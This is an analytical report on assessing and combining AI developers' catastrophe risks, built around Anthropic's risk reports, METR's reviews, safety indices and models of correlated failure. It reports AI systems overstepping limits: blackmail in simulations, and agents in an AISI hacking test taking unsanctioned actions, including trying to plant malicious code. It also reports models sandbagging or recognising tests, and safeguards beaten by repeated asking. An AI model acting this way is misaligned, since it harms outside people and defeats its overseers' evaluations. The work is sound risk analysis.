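The case depends heavily on claim 3. For most kinds of misalignment, Anthropic considers it likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, but it considers this only "somewhat likely" for misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The case therefore depends on such misalignment being rare.

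Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they are reasonably independent. To use invented figures, if the odds that a model has a hidden fault start out even and each line of evidence divides them by three, four independent lines would bring the probability down to about 1%, while four that repeated the same observation would bring it down only to 25%.

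These claims are probably not fully independent, because at least two of them rely on how models behave while people are watching. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, explains that a model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, for example to improve its chances of release. Such a model could appear better behaved and less capable than it was, which would weaken both claim 1 and claim 3. The other limitations Anthropic lists are that models may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

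Some of the safeguards behind claims 5 and 6 block an action, and others review it afterwards. Reviewing an action afterwards works only if somebody can still undo the damage. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a similar objection, that "detection is not prevention", to developers' reliance on reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning.

#### What METR could check

METR's reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside review depends on access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording. Anthropic had also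 counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Someone who heard only that METR had endorsed the conclusion would not have known that Anthropic's published argument for it was weak.

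*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. A reviewer who sees only the report can find bad inferences in it but is unlikely to notice relevant facts that its writers left out.

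METR had far more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because a developer that is slow to recognise that it has crossed a threshold will also be slow to take the precautions tied to it.

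Readers can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable motive, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it described the important gaps, but the public can't check many of the reasons behind those conclusions.

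There are some grounds for that trust. According to Scripps News, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also published criticism of Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its embedded team's assessments. The team is being embedded to help evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Even if that works, everyone else will still understand those systems less well than the evaluators do.

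A verdict of "low" also doesn't specify a probability. An annual risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000 might both be called low, although the first is a hundred times the second. Other developers are no more precise. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers they assessed had published probabilities for the risks it had identified, and that all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

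### Which developers outsiders have examined

Most of this evidence is about Anthropic, because it publishes a lot and gives outsiders access. Comparisons that cover more companies rely on shallower evidence. For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded the nine companies from A to F in six domains. The Future of Life Institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, which it had gathered from public sources and a survey it sent to the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

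| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
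| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The institute's summary says no company scored above C-, but the best grade in its scorecard is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. Six of the nine companies failed this domain.

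The ranking also depends on the subject. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta on current harms, although Meta is ahead of them overall. Other assessors rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta's framework one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind's, because they scored only what each framework commits the company to, and Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion.

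Of the eight companies that the institute also graded in December 2025, four received a lower grade in July, three received the same grade, and only Meta received a higher one. These changes in grade are better evidence of a trend than changes in rank, provided that the reviewers applied the same standard both times. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the July grades leave out anything that came to light over the summer. For example, OpenAI's C does not reflect the Hugging Face attack.

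#### What silence does to a grade

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to the news agency AFP. These four companies rank lowest in the index. The survey asked about practices that are hard to see from outside, such as whistleblower protection, so an F for governance may mean that a company has no such practices or only that the reviewers found no evidence of them.

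Failure to answer probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, barely above the 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. Z.ai's governance grade was even lower, an F to Alibaba Cloud's D-. Answering can't help a company much if it has little to report, and such a company also has less reason to answer.

Not answering could have changed the order near the bottom of the scorecard, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the bottom and the top. Overall scores are close to the average of the six domain grades, which allows a rough estimate. If not answering lowered xAI's marks in governance and information sharing by a full grade each, which seems a generous guess, answering would have raised its overall score by two-sixths of a point, from 0.65 to about 0.98. That would have put xAI ahead of Z.ai but still well behind Meta. Mistral would need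 about one more full grade in every domain to catch up with Meta.

Mistral's objection about open-weight models doesn't account for that distance either, since the company also failed in governance.

Missing answers are a bigger problem for claims about how common a practice is. If all five companies that answered had a certain precaution, such as a team that can halt a release, the share among all nine could be anywhere from 56%, if none of the other four had one, to 100%, if all of them did. The survey alone can't narrow that range, so any single figure depends on an assumption about the companies that didn't answer.

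#### The developers nobody graded

The range is wider still for the whole industry. The index and the framework study together cover sixteen companies. Stelling and colleagues name four others that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute. That makes twenty, and the list is still incomplete. If five of the twenty were known to have a precaution and nothing were known about the rest, the true share among the twenty could be from 25% to 100%.

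The companies studied most closely are those that already do comparatively well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. The same four companies hold the top four places in the index. METR's findings about them may therefore be a poor guide to how safe other developers are, and would most likely overstate it.

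An unexamined developer is not necessarily more dangerous, however, since its models may be too weak to cause the harm in question.

### How much a clean record proves

Results can be observed without permission to inspect a company, so they might seem a better guide than documents. If none of the nine companies in the index causes a catastrophe in the next three years, say an event that kills at least a thousand people, that will make 27 developer-years without one, which sounds reassuring.

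To see how reassuring it is, suppose that each developer has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that the years and developers are independent of one another. The probability of a clean record is then

(1 − *p*)^27

If *p* were 1%, the probability of a clean record would be 76%. If *p* were 5%, it would still be 25%. The probability doesn't fall to 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis with 95% confidence, until *p* reaches about 10.5%.

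Under the statistical rule of three, if no event occurs in *n* trials, the event rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the chance of seeing no events when three are expected is about 5%. For 27 developer-years, that limit is 3/27, or about 11% a year for each developer. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 event-free developer-years, or about 33 years for nine companies.

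The record is as compatible with a risk of one in a million as with a risk of 11%, so someone who has other reasons to believe the risk is tiny need not change their mind. But the record gives other people little reason to believe it.

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can infer from a bad record. If one catastrophe had occurred in the 27 developer-years, the 95% interval for the annual risk would be about 0.1% to 19%. One event would prove that catastrophes are possible but leave their frequency almost as uncertain as before.

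The calculation also assumes that people would have noticed every event. That is plausible for a thousand deaths, but less so for smaller incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search of its old test runs missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found only later.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. If the nine developers use similar methods, they are more likely to avoid a catastrophe in the same years. In the extreme case, where they all fail together or not at all, the 27 developer-years amount to only three separate trials, and the record is compatible with an annual risk of up to 63%.

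The assumption that risk stays constant is the hardest to defend, because the models keep changing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Benchmarks measure ability rather than danger, and better safeguards may have offset some of any added risk. But years without incidents are poor evidence about the safety of models more capable than the ones in use during those years.

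Suppose, for example, that each developer's annual rate of catastrophes doubles every year, starting at *r*. Over three years, the expected number of catastrophes across nine developers is

9 × (*r* + 2*r* + 4*r*) = 63*r*

By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a clean record rules out only expected totals above about three, so *r* could be as high as 4.8%. At that value, the fourth-year rate of 8*r* would be 38%, which gives each developer roughly a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe that year.

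## How the risks of several developers add up

How developers' risks combine into a figure for the industry depends on the kind of harm. The simplest case is a catastrophe that each developer might cause by itself.

### The chance that at least one developer fails

Let *p*₁ be the probability that developer 1 causes a catastrophe this year, *p*₂ the same probability for developer 2, and so on. Developer 1 then gets through the year without causing one with probability 1 − *p*₁. If the developers' failures are independent, the probability that all *n* of them get through the year is the product of these figures, and the probability that at least one fails is whatever remains:

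1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The table applies the formula to nine developers. The inputs are illustrative, since developers don't publish such probabilities.

| Annual risk of each developer (illustrative) | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year |
|---|---|
| All nine at 1% | 8.6% |
| Eight at 1%, one at 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Eight at 1%, one at 10% | 17.0% |

A developer that becomes ten times safer than its competitors lowers the industry's total risk by less than one percentage point. Shutting down altogether would lower it only slightly more, to 7.7%. A developer ten times as dangerous as the others nearly doubles the total risk.

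The dangerous developer changes the total more because it added nine percentage points of risk, while the careful one had only one to remove. A point adds about the same amount to the total whichever developer it comes from. For the same reason, improving the worst developer can reduce the total far more than improving the best. If the developer at 10% got down to 5%, the total would fall from 17.0% to 12.3%, a bigger reduction than if five of the other eight shut down.

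Adding the risks together gives nearly the same answer when they are small. Nine risks of 1% add up to 9%, slightly more than the correct 8.6%, because addition counts a year in which two developers fail as two bad years. With larger risks, the sum can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. Nine risks of 20% add up to 180%, while the formula gives 87%.

Small annual risks also build up over time. If nine developers each had a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every year for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 60%.

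The formula assumes that the developers' failures are independent, which is doubtful for companies that share methods and suppliers. But however closely their failures are linked, the combined risk can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all. If nine developers each have a 1% risk, the combined risk must be between 1% and 9%.

### Limits for one model and limits for society

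A limit on total risk can also be divided among developers. Suppose a government decided that society should accept no more than a 1% annual risk of catastrophe from AI. If nine developers shared that allowance equally, each could carry only about 0.11%. If each instead kept its own risk just below 1%, the total could be almost nine times society's limit, even though each developer might seem to be respecting it.

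The limits that developers have promised to set are narrower still. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which "severe risks posed by a model or system" become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). A December 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice likewise covered when work on "a general-purpose AI model" should stop. Both texts concern a single model or system, so neither limits the total risk from one developer's models or from all developers' models together.

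If each of the nine developers had three models in use, and the 27 models failed independently, each model's risk could be at most about 0.037% to keep the total risk to society within 1%. If each model's risk were instead just under 1%, the total would be nearly 24%. A limit per model therefore allows more risk to society each time somebody releases another model. A limit per developer also allows more risk when new companies enter, since twenty developers at 0.11% each would have a combined risk of about 2.2%.

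Checking one model at a time can also miss dangers, because models that are safe on their own may be unsafe in combination. Raman and colleagues account for this by including cascading and simultaneous failures among the intolerable risks.

Most thresholds can't be added up because they are not probabilities. The Seoul commitments let a company define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or where people use it, as well as by estimates of risk. A typical capability threshold might be that a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. If nine developers all use that threshold, we still can't calculate their combined risk from it.

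Probabilities would be easier to combine but harder to obtain. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, and they recommend leaving a margin of safety. A society-wide limit would need a particularly wide margin because it would depend on uncertain estimates from every developer. Somebody would also have to set the limit and divide it among developers. Governments are the obvious candidates, but when 27 countries and the EU announced in Seoul that they intended to define thresholds, these were also for frontier AI systems.

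### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which are things like flood defences that protect everyone regardless of who paid for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that what a community ends up with is not always the sum of what its members provide. He compared three rules:

- Under the **sum** rule, the community gets the total of all contributions.
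- Under the **weakest-link** rule, it gets only as much as the smallest contribution.
- Under the **best-shot** rule, it gets as much as the largest.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. If the strength of the city's wall depends on the total work of all the builders, the sum matters. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, the weakest link matters. If there are several walls and attackers have to get over the highest, the best shot matters.

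In Varian's model, where effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable under the sum rule but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because any newcomer might be the weakest.

#### Misuse and the weakest accessible model

The risk of deliberate misuse tends to depend on the developer with the weakest safeguards, because criminals can choose which model to ask. Suppose that eight of nine developers block 99% of dangerous requests and the ninth blocks half. If criminals spread their requests evenly, about 6% will succeed. If they send them all to the ninth developer, 50% will succeed, even if one of the other eight perfects its safeguards.

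The weakest link here is the least protected model that the criminal can obtain and that is capable enough for the job. Often it will be an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking a few more times. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, also helped with offensive hacking without any pushback.

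But attackers do not always choose the least protected model. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 was using Claude Code, which Anthropic monitors, even though anyone could download open-weight models. The group may have thought a more capable tool was worth the risk of detection. If so, safeguards on the best models do some good even when worse-protected models are available, because the safeguards push attackers towards weaker tools. Some criminals will also lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model or won't know which one to pick.

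The weakest-link rule also leaves out how poorly protected models can help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but large technology companies may be able to keep up with attackers.

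#### Accidents and the number of users

Accidents in ordinary use come closer to the sum rule, with each developer weighted by how much people use its models. Suppose one developer has 500 million weekly users and its models cause serious harm to one user in ten million each week. Another has 5 million weekly users and a rate ten times as high. The more careful developer's models still cause 50 cases a week, while the less careful developer's cause five.

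Reasoning from a few developers to the whole industry can work quite well for accident risk. If outsiders have good evidence about the companies that serve most users, they know most of the total, and a developer with few users can't change it much, even if its record is terrible. A new company doesn't necessarily add to the total, because it may take its users from existing companies.

Counting users is a crude way to measure exposure, though. A single agent with access to a hospital's records could do more damage than a chatbot that a million people ask for recipes. If a small developer sold mainly to hospitals and power companies, its share of users would greatly understate its share of the risk.

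#### Models that act against their developers' intentions

The formula for at least one failure suits these cases best, because the harm starts with one developer's model and no outsider has to choose that model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the precautions that other developers were taking with their own models did nothing to prevent it. The formula does not fit perfectly, because how far such an attack gets also depends on the defences it meets, which other developers may have helped to build.

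#### Defensive research and the best shot

A discovery that makes AI safer only has to be made once. Hirshleifer says the best-shot rule tends to arise when there is a single, overwhelmingly important prize that anyone's effort might win. A reliable way to detect hidden aims in a model would be such a prize, and everyone could benefit from it even if only one of the nine developers had done any research.

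Under the best-shot rule, everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else to provide the public good. Hirshleifer concluded that communities underprovide public goods most severely under this rule and least severely under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can rely on the efforts of others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports experiments that strongly supported both predictions.

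The encouraging half of that result may not apply to AI. A villager who neglects a stretch of dyke gets flooded along with everyone else, but an AI company whose model helps a criminal may suffer only a small part of the harm. The company therefore has less reason than the villager to avoid being the weakest link.

A discovery protects people only if developers use it. The company that makes it may keep it secret for commercial reasons, and even if the company publishes it, the least careful developer may ignore it. So although finding a defence follows the best-shot rule, putting it into practice may follow the weakest-link rule. Varian notes that many real systems mix the rules.

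### Whether one developer can spoil or save the rest

People who disagree about whether a single responsible AI company makes much difference often make different assumptions about how developers' risks combine. Some think that one bad developer can make the whole industry unsafe, while others think that one good developer can make it safe.

The argument that one careless developer can make the whole industry unsafe starts from harms that any single developer could cause. Caution by other developers cannot make up for a catastrophe. Attack also tends to be easier than defence, because an attacker needs only one of the gaps that a defender has to close. If a careful developer is ahead, its lead gives everyone else some time, but less careful developers will eventually reach the same capability. To prevent the harm permanently, the careful developer would have to persuade or equip every one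 of them to act safely.

Even a security fix can help attackers, because publishing it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an example from October 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 took Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

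The argument that one developer can make the whole industry safe is that others can use what it learns. If one company showed by experiment that ordinary training produces models that seek power, every other developer and every regulator would have a reason to act. If one company found a cheap way to make models do what their users want, even careless competitors would have a selfish reason to copy it, because customers would prefer such models. A company with a large lead could also use its models to find and repair flaws in the world's software before anyone else's models could exploit them.

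On this view, having many developers can be an advantage. If each of nine developers had a 10% chance of finding a method that made everyone's models safe, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of them would find such a method. But if each also had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would also be a 61% chance of at least one catastrophe.

The dispute is largely about whether the solution reaches the careless developer before that developer causes irreparable harm. The answer depends on the type of harm. A repaired program protects everybody who installs the update, so one good developer can do a lot against cyberattacks. Immunizing people takes longer than updating software, so it is much harder to compensate for one developer whose model helps to create a pathogen. One good developer probably makes less difference as models become able to cause damage that nobody can undo.

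### The unilateralist's curse

One developer can cause harm to everyone else without being selfish or reckless. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, brought about two dozen European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but Austin's were enough to start a population that destroyed large areas of farmland.

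Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people could each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each will act if the action seems beneficial. Their judgements will differ because everybody makes mistakes, so whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the average. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be optimistic enough to go ahead with a bad idea.

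In their model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors and *V* is negative, the chance that any one person wrongly thinks the action is worthwhile is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This is the formula for at least one failure again, with a mistaken judgement as the failure.

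As an illustration, suppose nine developers are each deciding whether to release the weights of a powerful model. Release would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, so each has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring release. If each acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one releases the weights is about 50% with four developers and 79% with all nine. If the nine followed a majority vote instead, the chance of a wrong release would be 0.7%.

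As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, defer to a vote, or demand a bigger apparent benefit before acting. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if two people could act, each should do so only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation of the error. If four could act, the threshold is a full standard deviation.

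They also raise the question of who should vote. A vote among developers able to release a powerful model leaves out anyone who thought it unwise to build one, and everyone else the release would affect.

The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement. Suppose a joint pause in AI development would have a value of +1 but would fail if any of the nine developers refused to take part. With the same errors, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them wrongly judges the pause harmful and blocks it. A pledge to pause only if competitors also pause has this problem.

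The model applies to AI developers only roughly. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, since they read much of the same research. Their commercial motives could also push them towards releasing an AI system or keeping it to themselves. In the model, a release also does the same harm whichever developer makes it, but a developer that releases weights after a similar system is available adds less harm.

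A more basic objection is that unilateral action has often been good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't support their principle. This somewhat overstates the concession. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether the principle would have done good overall, and suggested that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures.

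The objection is weaker for open-weight releases than for most unilateral acts. Many failed experiments can be stopped, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### How long a leader's safeguards keep a capability out of reach

Once an open-weight model can do what a closed one can, the safeguards on the closed model no longer keep that capability from people who want to misuse it. The open-weight lag is the time it takes open-weight models to catch up.

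In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model.

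Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. The leading companies also don't always release their most capable models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

A lag in general ability doesn't show how soon a particular dangerous capability will become available. In July, AISI tested only hacking and estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. One of these attacks, on a company's network, had 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours.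 AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

Later estimates don't show a clear trend. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, but its tests differed from AISI's, so the two figures don't prove that the gap grew. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the gap between Chinese and Western models could widen to about nine months. American export controls are making it harder for Chinese developers to get computing power, and Western companies are getting better at preventing "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days behind.

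An average lag may also be a poor guide after a sudden advance. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the usual lag had applied, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. AISI warned that its results were not a prediction that this would happen. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it was well behind the leading American models at hacking, although ahead of GLM-5.2.

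How much such a delay reduces the risk depends on the period considered. Suppose that a new capability brings a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe once anyone can use it freely, and no risk while it is behind safeguards. Both figures are illustrative, and the second overstates how well safeguards work. Without any safeguards, the risk over the first year would be 11.4%. If the safeguards held for four months, until an open-weight model caught up, the risk would be 7.7%, and if they held for seven months, it would be 4.9%. Over ten years, though, a four-month delay would lower the risk only from 70% to 69%.

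A longer-lasting benefit depends on how people use the lag. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can look for and fix weaknesses. If they used the four months to halve the monthly risk from then on, the ten-year risk would fall to about 44%.

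## Shared causes of failure across developers

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that developers fail independently, but they hire the same contractors, train on much of the same text and read the same research, so a single mistake can affect several of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An aircraft may carry three copies of a critical part so that it can survive losing one, but the copies don't help if something breaks all three. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

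### What dependence changes

If nine developers each have a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 1% and 9%. It reaches 9% only if no two developers fail in the same year, for example because the first failure leads the other eight to pause training. The chance that all nine fail varies far more. It is 0.01⁹, or one in a billion billion, if they fail independently, and 1% if they always fail together.

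Real developers are probably somewhere in between. In the table below, part of each developer's 1% comes from a shared cause that makes all nine fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that developer.

| Share of each developer's risk that comes from the shared cause | At least one fails | All nine fail | A second developer fails, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
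| None | 8.6% | Practically zero | 1% |
| One tenth | 7.9% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Half | 4.9% | 0.5% | 50% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 100% |

A shared cause of failure makes reasoning from one developer to another more reliable. If each developer has a 1% risk of failing in a given year, a failure at one leaves another's risk at 1% when they share no cause, but raises it to 50% when half the risk is shared. A shared cause also makes simultaneous failure a real possibility. Even if only a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance that every developer fails in the same year is one in a thousand.

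The average number of failures is the same in every row, at 0.09 a year. Dependence only concentrates the failures in fewer, worse years. This reduces the danger from catastrophes that nobody could recover from, because one such catastrophe is as bad as nine, and dependence cuts the chance of having at least one from 8.6% to 1%. But concentration is worse when other developers could have helped to contain the harm. For example, a hospital whose AI supplier fails can switch to another supplier only if one is still working.

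That favorable result also assumes that each developer's risk stays at 1%. In practice, a careless contractor who starts working for all nine developers probably adds to each one's existing risk, which would make the figures in every column worse.

### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Companies that work separately might be expected to make different mistakes. Based on that assumption, some engineers in the 1980s hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most of the programs agreed on. This works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

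In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

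Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs failed many of the same tests, while other pairs never failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 of the million tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936, including all of those 323. Someone who knew which tests the Virginia program failed could therefore have predicted about a third of that Irvine program's failures, but none of the failures of several other programs.

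About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but causes errors because of a computer's limited precision. Such shared faults can occur without copying. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. If that is also true of AI, developers could share a failing without sharing a contractor or any data, because they are all working on the same hard problem.

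The experiment covered one small program, and supporters of the voting method disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Butler and Finelli make a more general argument that doesn't depend on who was right. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that when systems must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that they fail independently. AI catastrophes are rare enough to raise the same problem, so anyone who multiplies developers' risks together is assuming independence that the record can't confirm.

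Language models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models in three collections, of 349, 71 and 20 models, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them. More accurate models had more errors in common. If that is also true of dangerous failures, a frontier developer's models are a better guide to another frontier developer's models than to a small developer's.

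*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on over 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had a 50% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, the chance of even one such question would have been about one in eleven million. Some of the 160 may be unusually hard or have a mistake in the answer key. Either would be a shared cause of failure, but only the difficulty would matter outside the test.

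Correlated errors can overstate how much models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture explain this. But the models were all forecasting the same events, so a surprising outcome would make them all wrong in the same direction. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned nothing from the same source.

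### The same test for several developers' models

Models that miss the same quiz questions may not misbehave in the same situations, so this has to be tested directly by putting several developers' models in the same situation. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment" that placed 16 models in simulated companies. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail.

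In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

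The models did not all have the same number of runs, so the raw counts need adjusting.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

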